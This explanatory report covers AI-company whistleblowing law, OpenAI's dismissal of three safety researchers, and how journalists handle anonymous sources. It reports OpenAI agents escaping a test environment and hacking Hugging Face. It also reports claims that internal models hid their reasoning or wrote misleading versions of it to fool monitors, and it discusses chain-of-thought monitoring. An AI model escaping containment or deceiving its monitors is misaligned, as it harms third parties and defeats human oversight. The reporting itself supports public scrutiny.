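xAI had to show a judge that Li had probably taken something secret. Meta needed only Wynn-Williams's signature and her words. The book became a bestseller despite the order, and in April 2025 she testified about Meta to a Senate subcommittee.

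Her case is the closest known example of an AI developer taking legal action to silence a former employee, but most of the memoir is about how Facebook's leaders behaved and dealt with governments, not the safety of AI models.

### Why no company has sued over a safety warning

Firing a safety researcher is cheaper and quieter than suing her. A lawsuit would draw far more attention to her warning, and she could ask the court to make the company hand over internal documents that supported her. California courts can also dismiss weak lawsuits over speech on public issues early and make the company pay the speaker's legal costs. Many warnings are also opinions, and OpenAI and Anthropic have largely given up the clauses that restricted those.

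Companies could have put pressure on people in private, even though no lawsuits are known. A lawyer's letter can be enough to stop someone from speaking, and arbitration is usually closed to the public.

At least one employee has sued a developer. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that he repeatedly told his supervisors the company was neglecting safety as it built Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025 before he could present his concerns to its leaders. He sued in California state court in June 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). SB 53's protections took effect about three months after his dismissal, so he will probably have to rely on older laws such as section 1102.5, which protects a complaint about neglected safety only if the employee also suspected a breach of the law.

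### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profit groups

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring to demand documents from at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. It sent them subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for evidence. NBC News reported that several of the groups saw this as an attempt to intimidate them.

One was Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. That October, its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him for a list of everyone his group had talked to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and former employees.

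OpenAI's Jason Kwon responded that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that took Musk's side. That is a legitimate question in a lawsuit, and companies often subpoena non-parties. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk had funded them. Kwon's explanation accounts for questions about money better than for requests for messages about a state safety bill, which had little obvious bearing on Musk's claims.

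Some of the criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his whole career by saying so.

A subpoena does not prove that anyone leaked, and its recipient can ask a judge to narrow it. But even a subpoena that fails can affect employees, because a researcher thinking of contacting a non-profit now has to consider that her former employer might demand the messages in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with her.

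## What happened when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers?

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026, after investigating a leak about the design of its models. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that their views on safety played no part in the decision. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Balesni called the firings "pretextual". OpenAI has not published what its investigators found, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

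| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's AI agents escape a test environment and hack the company Hugging Face. OpenAI discloses this on 21 July |
| August | Balesni and colleagues draft a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable |
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the hack |
| 1 September | The Information reports that OpenAI's Astra model reveals less of its thinking |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have |
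| Late September | OpenAI's security team questions the three and inspects their personal phones |
| About 1 October | OpenAI dismisses all three |
| 8 October | The three publish a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. OpenAI replies the next morning |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to Altman |
| 13 November | The Democrats' deadline passes with no public answer |

Neither side seems to dispute these events. They disagree about what the researchers told outsiders, whether they had permission, and why OpenAI dismissed them.

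### METR's inquiry into the hack

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (AI systems that can work unsupervised for a long time), according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against OpenAI that November. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

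OpenAI let METR carry out a limited inquiry. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Greenblatt had publicly called for an investigation. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI nevertheless made Korbak its main technical contact for the inquiry. He wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on the private messaging app Signal.

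METR's report revealed how large the attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic less than two weeks later, described it as a shock. It also led to criticism of OpenAI in Congress. The office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said on 2 September that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Sen. Richard Blumenthal objected to steps OpenAI had reportedly taken to limit independent accountability (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*).

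A sanctioned disclosure had therefore harmed OpenAI considerably. That gives the company a possible reason to resent the people who worked most closely with METR, but it is not evidence that OpenAI acted on any resentment.

### Balesni's proposal and the Astra report

The researchers also wanted AI developers to keep the "chain of thought" readable. This is the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. People can read it to check what a model is planning, and OpenAI's researchers used it to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but people would have less of that reasoning to read. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, that urged developers to preserve this way of monitoring models.

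In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he had OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. He sent Greenblatt a version of it, and says he had first removed company secrets.

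Removing every secret from a document like this is hard. If an OpenAI researcher argues urgently against a particular kind of design, a well-informed reader may guess that OpenAI is considering it. Greenblatt had written about the idea first, so he already knew such designs were possible. Outsiders can't check whether he learned anything about OpenAI's own plans from Balesni's draft.

The Information reported on 1 September that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also warned of a race to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak.

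### What the investigators suspected

OpenAI's security team questioned the three researchers and some other employees. According to Balesni, the investigators told him that they suspected Greenblatt of the leak, and they wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with Greenblatt. When they inspected the phones, they found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear.

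If this suspicion is right, someone at OpenAI told Greenblatt about the design, and he told The Information. Nobody has published evidence that either happened. Greenblatt told the Wall Street Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters. METR and Redwood both said they took confidentiality seriously, but METR has since hired him, so neither organisation is neutral.

OpenAI has not publicly blamed the three for the article. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they do not know who was responsible, and that the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is plausible, because a report that OpenAI already had a less readable model could encourage rivals to build one. But an employee alarmed by the design might also have wanted the public to know about it.

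The disappearing messages are equally hard to interpret. Korbak called the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and it does limit what a thief could read on a stolen phone. It also deletes messages that could have shown whether he and Balesni kept to their permission. If the messages are gone, both OpenAI and the two researchers may be unable to prove whether the two leaked anything.

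### Two accounts of each dismissal

About a week after inspecting the phones, OpenAI called the three researchers to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The researchers say the company gave its reasons only verbally. The NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026) quotes the posts in which they described those conversations.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | What remains unpublished |
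|---|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way and dealt with an outsider through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood | What he told METR and Greenblatt, and which rule OpenAI thinks he broke |
| **Balesni** | He was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had permission, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details | The version he shared, and any written record of the permission |
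| **Wang** | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had permission to use the inbox for recruiting, had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and opened one sensitive email by mistake | The access records, and what OpenAI objects to apart from the access |

OpenAI has discussed the three as a group in its public statements. In the first, which did not name them, it said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". "Accessing" presumably refers to Wang. On 9 October the company added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

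The company later said that Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. It has not said whether it objected to how she used that access or to something else. Wang says she reported the mistaken click to the executive within minutes and shared the email with nobody. The letter also mentions a rumour about a "shared board-level memo". The three say that OpenAI never raised the rumour with them and that it rests on a mistaken assumption. OpenAI does not seem to have made the accusation publicly.

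OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. It generally keeps employment matters private, and it could hardly explain which secret it thinks they shared without revealing part of it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests another possible reason. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly why it dismissed him in 2024, and his account of the conversation made the company look worse. But OpenAI has damaged the researchers' reputations by announcing a serious breach without describing it, which makes the accusation hard for them to answer. Balesni publicly invited the company to put any specific concerns to them in writing, and predicted that it would not.

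The three were unusually outspoken, which makes many people suspect retaliation. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", but very happy that the company allowed him to write that. However, staff who want to work more closely with outsiders also exchange more messages with them, so any leak investigation is more likely to reach those staff. Many other OpenAI employees have criticised the pace of AI development. According to the letter, 394 of them signed the July petition on pacing, a term Wang coined. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has dismissed the rest.

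OpenAI also trusted Korbak with the METR inquiry while he was warning colleagues about monitoring. If OpenAI dismissed him for those warnings, as he believes, something must have changed by late September. The damaging METR report or the discovery of the Signal messages could explain the change.

### Why unclear permission mattered

A leak is a disclosure the company did not permit, so the dispute depends on what OpenAI had allowed. Greenblatt's two roles made this harder to establish. He was helping METR with an inquiry that OpenAI had approved, and he was also campaigning against the designs that OpenAI most wanted to keep secret. Korbak was allowed to discuss the agents' logs with him for the inquiry, and Balesni says he was allowed to discuss the proposal. Neither permission would have allowed them to tell Greenblatt how Astra worked.

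Even if the researchers had permission to talk to Greenblatt about these subjects, they could have broken a rule by using Signal. OpenAI's January 2026 policy treats the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct, which supports the company's case. That support is weaker if managers knew that staff used Signal and didn't object. Nobody has published evidence of how common Signal use was at OpenAI, or of how the company treated the other employees it questioned.

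The rules for the METR inquiry seem to have been especially unsettled. Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Someone in Korbak's position may have had to answer an evaluator's question before anyone had decided whether he could. Waiting for approval every time would have slowed an urgent inquiry and made METR wonder what OpenAI was hiding.

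Balesni relied on a different kind of permission. He says he believed that senior people supported his work, and that he checked in with his managers throughout. Even so, an executive who liked the idea of an industry agreement might have objected to the draft Balesni sent. A dated email approving the final text would largely settle whether OpenAI had authorised that disclosure, but a friendly conversation with a board member would not.

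The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to avoid developments that made its models harder to monitor, and to keep supporting open discussion with outside safety researchers. It also asked the company to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". Useful rules would need to specify at least who can approve a conversation, which subjects it may cover, which apps staff may use and how long they must keep the messages.

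OpenAI told its staff on 7 October that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In its public reply, it discussed evaluators, monitoring and internal debate, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but it did not set out rules for talking to outsiders. The agreements it announced with four assessors in November list the staff approved for some of those conversations, but they don't cover an employee who wants to send a proposal to someone like Greenblatt.

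### How the law might apply

No court has ruled on these dismissals, and as of early December 2026 none of the three researchers seems to have sued. The analysis below applies California law to an incomplete set of facts.

All three probably worked closely enough on serious risks to be covered employees under SB 53. Balesni tested models for misalignment, Korbak studied why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor, and Wang co-led a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI could reply that researching a risk differs from being responsible for it, but that seems a weak answer because the law's definition includes assessing the risk.

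The main obstacle to a claim is that METR is an external evaluator, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 of the Labor Code lists external evaluators as protected recipients, even those the company has invited to investigate. A jury could believe everything Korbak and Balesni say about their exit meetings and still find that OpenAI had broken neither law, because a company may generally dismiss someone for talking too much to a safety organisation. To win under these laws, they would have to show that a report to a protected recipient also contributed to their dismissal.

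Their internal advocacy reached suitable recipients. Balesni spoke to a senior executive and a board member, and Korbak says he raised concerns about monitoring for months. But OpenAI could describe Balesni's proposal as a policy recommendation about designs that companies might adopt in future, rather than a report of the specific danger or breach that SB 53 requires. Korbak's case looks somewhat better, because he was investigating a decline in particular existing models. He would still have to connect the decline to a possible catastrophe, for instance by showing that a model could conceal a cyberattack from the people monitoring it.

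Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law, whether or not it involves a catastrophe. Breaking into another company's computers can be a crime, so Korbak and Balesni could argue that what they told their superiors about the Hugging Face attack was a protected report. The section applies even if reporting was part of their job, and the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that it can protect a report of something the employer already knows. But OpenAI had asked for the investigation, so the two researchers would need evidence that the company punished them for what they found or for pressing the matter too hard.

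California's lawsuit over the attack, filed on 16 November, could help with one part of such a claim. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the company's reply that it has been open about the incident and that every major AI developer faces the same challenge. If one of the three had told a superior before October that OpenAI's public safety statements were false, the lawsuit would suggest that the belief was reasonable, but their published accounts do not describe such a report. Their letter to the safety committees can't have caused the dismissals, since they wrote it afterwards.

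Wang has the least obvious whistleblower claim. Her best-known act of advocacy was helping to inspire and then signing the July petition, which stated an opinion publicly and disclosed no hidden danger. Another part of California's Labor Code bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control employees' political activity, which might include petitioning the government. But Altman has said OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so she would struggle to show that OpenAI dismissed her over it.

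If any of the researchers proved that a protected report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Its best evidence would be a written rule that the researcher plainly knew about, proof of what they had shared, and earlier cases in which it had dismissed less outspoken employees for the same thing. The researchers would look for evidence against this, such as colleagues who used disappearing messages with outsiders and kept their jobs, or an executive's email complaining about their warnings. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing about their advocacy, because they had conducted it on Slack and in meetings with its leaders.

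An attorney general who is already suing OpenAI would be a safer recipient for anything the researchers still want to disclose, because federal law lets people confide trade secrets to such officials when they report a suspected violation.

### The letter from House Democrats

The 20 House Democrats, led by Casar, asked OpenAI 11 sets of questions, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

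The lawmakers described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" dismissed for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group". That description leaves out the central dispute, which is whether OpenAI had cleared the information for sharing. If it had, sharing it would be neither a leak nor, on its own, whistleblowing. The question about other dismissals could be more revealing. OpenAI could answer it with numbers, without discussing anyone's private affairs, and outsiders could then compare these three cases with others.

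Citing the New York Times, the letter also said that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. This warning may matter more than the dismissals. The letter does not appear to identify the two employees, and no public evidence shows that either was among the three OpenAI later dismissed.

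No answer from OpenAI seems to have become public by early December, though it may have replied privately. It did answer an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, and his office published that reply and called it "insufficient". The members could not enforce their deadline because their party was in the minority. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that Democrats will gain subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A committee could then demand the investigators' findings, which the researchers could otherwise get only by suing.

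### Has OpenAI pulled back from evaluators?

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. In late October the company disclosed that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood examined its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what it could share. METR was also one of the four assessors OpenAI announced on 16 November.

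Their milder fear, that OpenAI would restrict what evaluators could see, has more support. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its first assessment covers a single training run. The dismissals may not be the cause. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI he saw evaluators negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. If his recollection is right, then even before it dismissed him, OpenAI was offering less than Altman had promised.

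### Are other staff afraid to speak?

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but it is second-hand, Korbak was in a dispute with the company, and he did not say how many people had told him this. Former employees also predicted a chilling effect. Pamela Mishkin, who had already left OpenAI and so was not describing her own silence, said the dismissals would have a chilling effect on "any employee dissent".

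Mowshowitz noticed that nobody still at OpenAI had commented publicly on the case. Fear would explain their silence, but so would ignorance of the facts, respect for colleagues' privacy or agreement with the company. Many of the same people had signed the pacing petition, which their bosses supported.

Some employees have kept talking. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that on 24 November Axios published warnings about unreleased models at the two companies, based on more than two dozen sources. The dismissals could still have had a chilling effect at OpenAI, because the report does not give the number of sources who worked there. Frightened employees might also stop speaking openly to evaluators and talk anonymously to reporters instead, which would be bad for both OpenAI and the employees.

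Better evidence would come from comparing how often OpenAI's staff contacted outside safety researchers, or how many concerns they raised internally, before and after October. OpenAI could measure at least some of this but has published no figures. It says only that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI acted in good faith. If the three did break an important rule, a colleague who also talks to METR and doesn't know which rule it was cannot tell whether she could be dismissed too. She might cancel a call, leave a worrying result out of a message or ask a lawyer to approve a question that she would once have sent straight away. OpenAI could reassure her by publishing the rules that the three asked for, and it wouldn't have to discuss anyone's dismissal.

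## How do journalists use anonymous sources inside AI companies?

An anonymous source is a person whose identity a journalist knows but agrees not to publish. Much of what the public knows about arguments inside AI companies comes from people who speak anonymously because their contracts forbid them to speak at all. Readers don't know who the source is, so they have to judge the claim by how the journalist describes the source and by any other evidence that supports it.

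### Terms for talking to a reporter

Suppose a researcher wants to tell a reporter that her company switched off a monitoring system for a week. Associated Press (2024) defines four terms on which she could speak. If she speaks on the record, the reporter can quote her by name. On background, the reporter can publish the information under conditions they negotiate, typically with a description such as "a person who works on the company's safety team". On deep background, the reporter can use the information but cannot attribute it to anyone. If she speaks off the record, the reporter cannot publish what she says but can still try to get the same fact from someone else.

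Many people use terms like "off the record" loosely. An engineer who asks to go off the record may only mean that she doesn't want her name in the story. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* therefore advises reporters to avoid the jargon and agree with sources on the exact words they will print. It also treats a conversation as on the record by default once the reporter has introduced herself, so a source should settle the terms before she says anything important. How the story describes a source needs as much care as whether it names her. If only five people at a company test models for biological risks, calling one of them "a member of the biological risk team" narrows the company's search to those five.

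Major newsrooms publish rules on when reporters may offer anonymity. The Associated Press allows it only when the material is vital information rather than opinion or speculation, the reporter cannot get it any other way, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. A manager must know who the source is and approve the use. At NPR, only certain senior editors can approve anonymity, and they ask whether the source could suffer real harm for speaking, according to *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025). The Los Angeles Times' *Anonymous sources a ‘vexing problem’ in Washington* (2011) quotes guidelines that bar unnamed sources from speculating or making personal attacks.

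Newsrooms don't always follow their own rules. In a memo published in Gawker's *New York Times Warns Newsroom on Anonymous Sources* (2010), the Times's standards editor reported that editors had agreed, "yet again, that we often stray from our own guidelines". In 2016 the Times tightened its rules by requiring a top editor's approval (Poynter, 2016). Its use of anonymous sources fell by around 30% within months, according to VOA. That drop suggests that a fair number of earlier ones were unnecessary.

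### How reporters check a claim

A reporter who hears about the disabled monitor should first ask the researcher how she knows. She may have seen the settings herself, read about them in a message or heard about them at lunch. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources* recommends questioning an unfamiliar source extensively about how they know and why they can't be named.

The reporter can then ask for a document. A message written at the time doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it shows what people wrote before they knew it would matter. It can still be incomplete or forged, so the reporter may try to confirm it with another recipient. Publishing the whole document lets readers check it, as they could with the OpenAI exit papers Vox published in 2024. But a copy can reveal who leaked it, for example if the company gave each recipient a slightly different version. Reporters therefore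 often write only that they have "viewed" a message, and readers have to trust their account.

The Associated Press normally requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous. The sources need to be independent of each other, so two engineers who heard the story from the same colleague count as one. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' code, which the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* quotes, journalists should consider a source's motives before promising anonymity. The Associated Press also expects them to describe the motive to readers when it is relevant.

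Finally, the reporter asks the company for comment, partly out of fairness and partly to test the story. The company might show that the monitor was off for scheduled maintenance while a second one was running. If it replies only that it takes safety seriously, it has neither confirmed nor denied the story.

### Three reports from late 2026

Three reports about OpenAI and Anthropic used very different mixes of evidence. The New York Times published the first, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Axios published the other two, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) and, a day later, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

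| Report | Documents and public statements | Claims resting on unnamed people | Number of people | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New York Times, 29 September** | Internal messages that the reporters viewed | OpenAI added no safeguards after a warning about monitoring | Two employees gave the warning | OpenAI said it took concerns seriously but needed "to move faster" |
| **Axios, 24 November** | Public posts by executives and staff, and known incidents | Many employees think that internal models cannot be safely released | More than two dozen, across and outside both companies | Both companies described their precautions, and neither denied the main claim |
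| **Axios, 25 November** | Dario Amodei's public remarks and a slide from a lawsuit | Some Anthropic staff think people should hand authority to superintelligent AI | Not stated | Anthropic said Amodei supports human control, and he called the suggestion about his own views "absurd" |

### The emails at OpenAI

The Times had its best evidence for the two employees' warning about poor monitoring, because its reporters read the emails containing it. The House Democrats later cited that warning in their letter to Altman. It is less clear whether the reporters also read the executives' reply that testing had to move quickly. The article relies on the workers for the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures. The word "ignored" in the headline is the newspaper's judgement, although by its own account the executives replied to the warning and rejected it.

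Other evidence supports the general account. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a technical report on the attack. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Companies have little reason to invent evidence of their own carelessness. But these signs were in the models' behaviour, so they don't confirm what the two employees wrote or how executives answered them.

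*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, the Times article carried in full by DT Next, also quotes people by name. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. Patrick Wardle, a software security researcher at a nonprofit, said his team's report of a serious flaw had languished until he contacted friends at the company and its security chief, Dane Stuckey. Readers can compare these accounts because both men gave their names and could be asked for evidence. The reporters had also seen a message in which Stuckey told another group of researchers it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths to expose OpenAI's weaknesses. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid that group $6,500.

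Some of the article's other claims deserve less weight. Unnamed employees said that Stuckey and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. That could be accurate or an attempt to shift blame, and the article doesn't explain how the employees would know. The Times is also suing OpenAI over copyright, and it disclosed the lawsuit.

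The two workers who gave the warning are anonymous to the public, but the executives who received their emails presumably know who they are.

### Two dozen people on unreleased models

Axios had many more sources for its report of 24 November, but gave readers less to check. It described "more than two dozen sources" as "familiar with the internal debates", which can include former staff and outside researchers. Mills did not say how many worked at each company, or how many employees "many" meant. The sources could have accurately described a widespread fear at companies with thousands of staff, or they could have been a group of worried friends who assumed that everyone else agreed with them.

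Two dozen people may be enough to establish roughly that many employees hold a belief, but showing that the belief is right takes different evidence. The sources did make one claim that outsiders could test in principle. They said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. A safety researcher would want to know which models did this, in which tests and how often. Without those details, the claim could describe three odd results in a million runs or a model that deceives its testers every day.

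Some of the support was on the record. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI had announced on 28 September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its researchers had raised security concerns, so at least one decision of the kind Axios described was already public.

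In their replies, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company denied that staff were worried, but this doesn't settle whether they were, because a company may avoid discussing unreleased models either way. IBTimes UK noted that the report included no reply from executives to the fear that they would put profits before safety.

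### What Anthropic's staff think about handing over control

The Axios report of 25 November described "a common view inside Anthropic" that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and later "a consensus" among "some employees". It attributed this to people familiar with internal discussions but gave no number, so "some employees" could mean half the company or a small group.

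The documents in the report are authentic but are little evidence for that claim. One was a slide from several years ago, revealed in a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The phrase could have been a serious goal or a joke. The rest were public statements by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had told the Times that people would want AI to take over decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 he had imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving people orders. Axios also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

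Amodei objected the same day. He accepted that AI should do more tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, but said letting it govern people was a terrible idea. He accused the article of confusing the two. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him at length, including his argument that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He wrote that people should not give up their right to govern themselves, even if an autocrat made quicker or better decisions.

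Axios reported the Anthropic CEO's objection within hours (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by the story, which "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei's distinction is fair, and it explains the remark about life-critical cases if he was thinking of tasks like driving. It explains the remark about AI giving orders less well, although running a laboratory is not governing a country. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* pointed out that he did not address these earlier remarks. But Amodei is an authority only on his own views, so his post could not show what his employees believe, and Axios's reply added no evidence about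 them either. The argument moved to quotations that were already public, and the part of the story that depended on anonymous sources remained unresolved.

### When a court can make a reporter name a source

A company that cannot find a leaker may ask a court to make the reporter identify them. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled against Paul Branzburg, a Kentucky reporter who had watched two people make hashish and refused to identify them to a grand jury, which decides whether to bring criminal charges. The court held by five votes to four that the First Amendment did not excuse him from answering. One justice in the majority wrote separately that judges should weigh press freedom against the need for evidence case by case. Many lower courts have since relied on his opinion to give reporters some protection, especially in civil cases.

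California's shield law, which is in both the state constitution and the Evidence Code, goes further. It stops a judge from holding journalists in contempt, and so fining or jailing them, for refusing to reveal a source or unpublished material. The protection is strongest when a company suing someone else wants the reporter's evidence. If the company sues the reporter, a judge might still penalise her silence in other ways, such as by limiting her defence. A criminal defendant who needs the information for a fair trial can also sometimes overcome the protection.

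Apple tested these rules in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006). Two websites had published details of an unreleased Apple device for connecting musical instruments to a computer. Apple sued the unknown leakers and sent a subpoena to the company that handled one site's email. A trial judge allowed the subpoena, but a California appeals court reversed the decision for three reasons. Federal law barred the email company from handing over the contents of messages in a civil case. The shield law covered news websites as well as newspapers, and the judges declined to decide which journalism was "legitimate". Apple also had not exhausted other ways of finding the leaker, because it had questioned its employees but not made them testify under oath.

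The ruling probably gives a newsletter writer who covers AI the same protection as a newspaper reporter. It is less useful in federal court, where companies often bring trade-secret cases, as xAI did against its former engineer. Federal judges in California apply federal rules to claims under federal law. In civil cases those rules usually let a reporter keep a source secret unless the information is important to the case and the company cannot get it elsewhere.

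A reporter may be protected when she publishes material that her source had no right to share. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast a phone call between two teachers' union officials that an unknown person had illegally recorded. The Supreme Court held that he was not liable, because he had played no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. A reporter who receives an email about poor monitoring of a dangerous model is in a similar position, even if the sender broke an NDA. Her position would be much weaker if she had helped the source break into a colleague's account. The Court also left open whether the same rule would cover trade secrets, so publishing the monitoring system's technical design would be riskier than reporting that the monitoring was poor.

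### Why the source can still lose her job

None of these rules protects the source from her employer. The shield law lets the reporter refuse to answer questions, but it doesn't stop the company from reading its own access records and interviewing staff. OpenAI's investigation after The Information's report on the Astra model extended to employees' personal phones, and OpenAI seems to have needed nothing from the journalists. An employer can usually dismiss someone on suspicion alone, without the kind of permission Apple needed from a judge to see one website's email.

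*O'Grady* may even make things worse for employees. The court protected the websites partly because Apple could have pressed its own staff harder, so a company that wants to question a reporter has a reason to question its employees under oath first.

The source has some rights against the reporter. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative warns that a promise of anonymity can be a binding contract. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a political consultant sue two newspapers that had promised to keep his name secret and then printed it, and he lost his job the day they did. However, the reporter cannot promise that the employer won't work out who talked, and no court will make her pay damages if it does.

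### Objections to anonymous sourcing

Nobody outside the newsroom can question an unnamed critic. After the Axios report on unreleased models, Representative Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". If they were named, a congressional committee could ask them which model misbehaved and who decided to keep training it. An unnamed source can also exaggerate without damaging their reputation, or may not exist at all. Janet Cooke of the Washington Post won a Pulitzer Prize in 1981 for a story about a child heroin addict she had invented. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by the Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 68% of Americans said anonymous sourcing had at least some influence on whether they found a story credible.

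Newsrooms defend anonymous sources by saying they would often have no story without them. WLRN's *According To Anonymous Sources* (2018) argues that if a reporter refuses anonymity, the source usually stays silent rather than telling the same story on the record. AI employees have unusually strong reasons to insist on anonymity, since a California worker who goes to the press has little protection and may have most of her wealth in her employer's shares. The rule that an editor must know a source's identity also makes it harder for a reporter to invent a source. And a company can sometimes respond to an accusation without knowing who made it. OpenAI could answer the Times by publishing its executives' full email exchange with the two employees, though it would find it much harder to refute the claim that "many" people are afraid.

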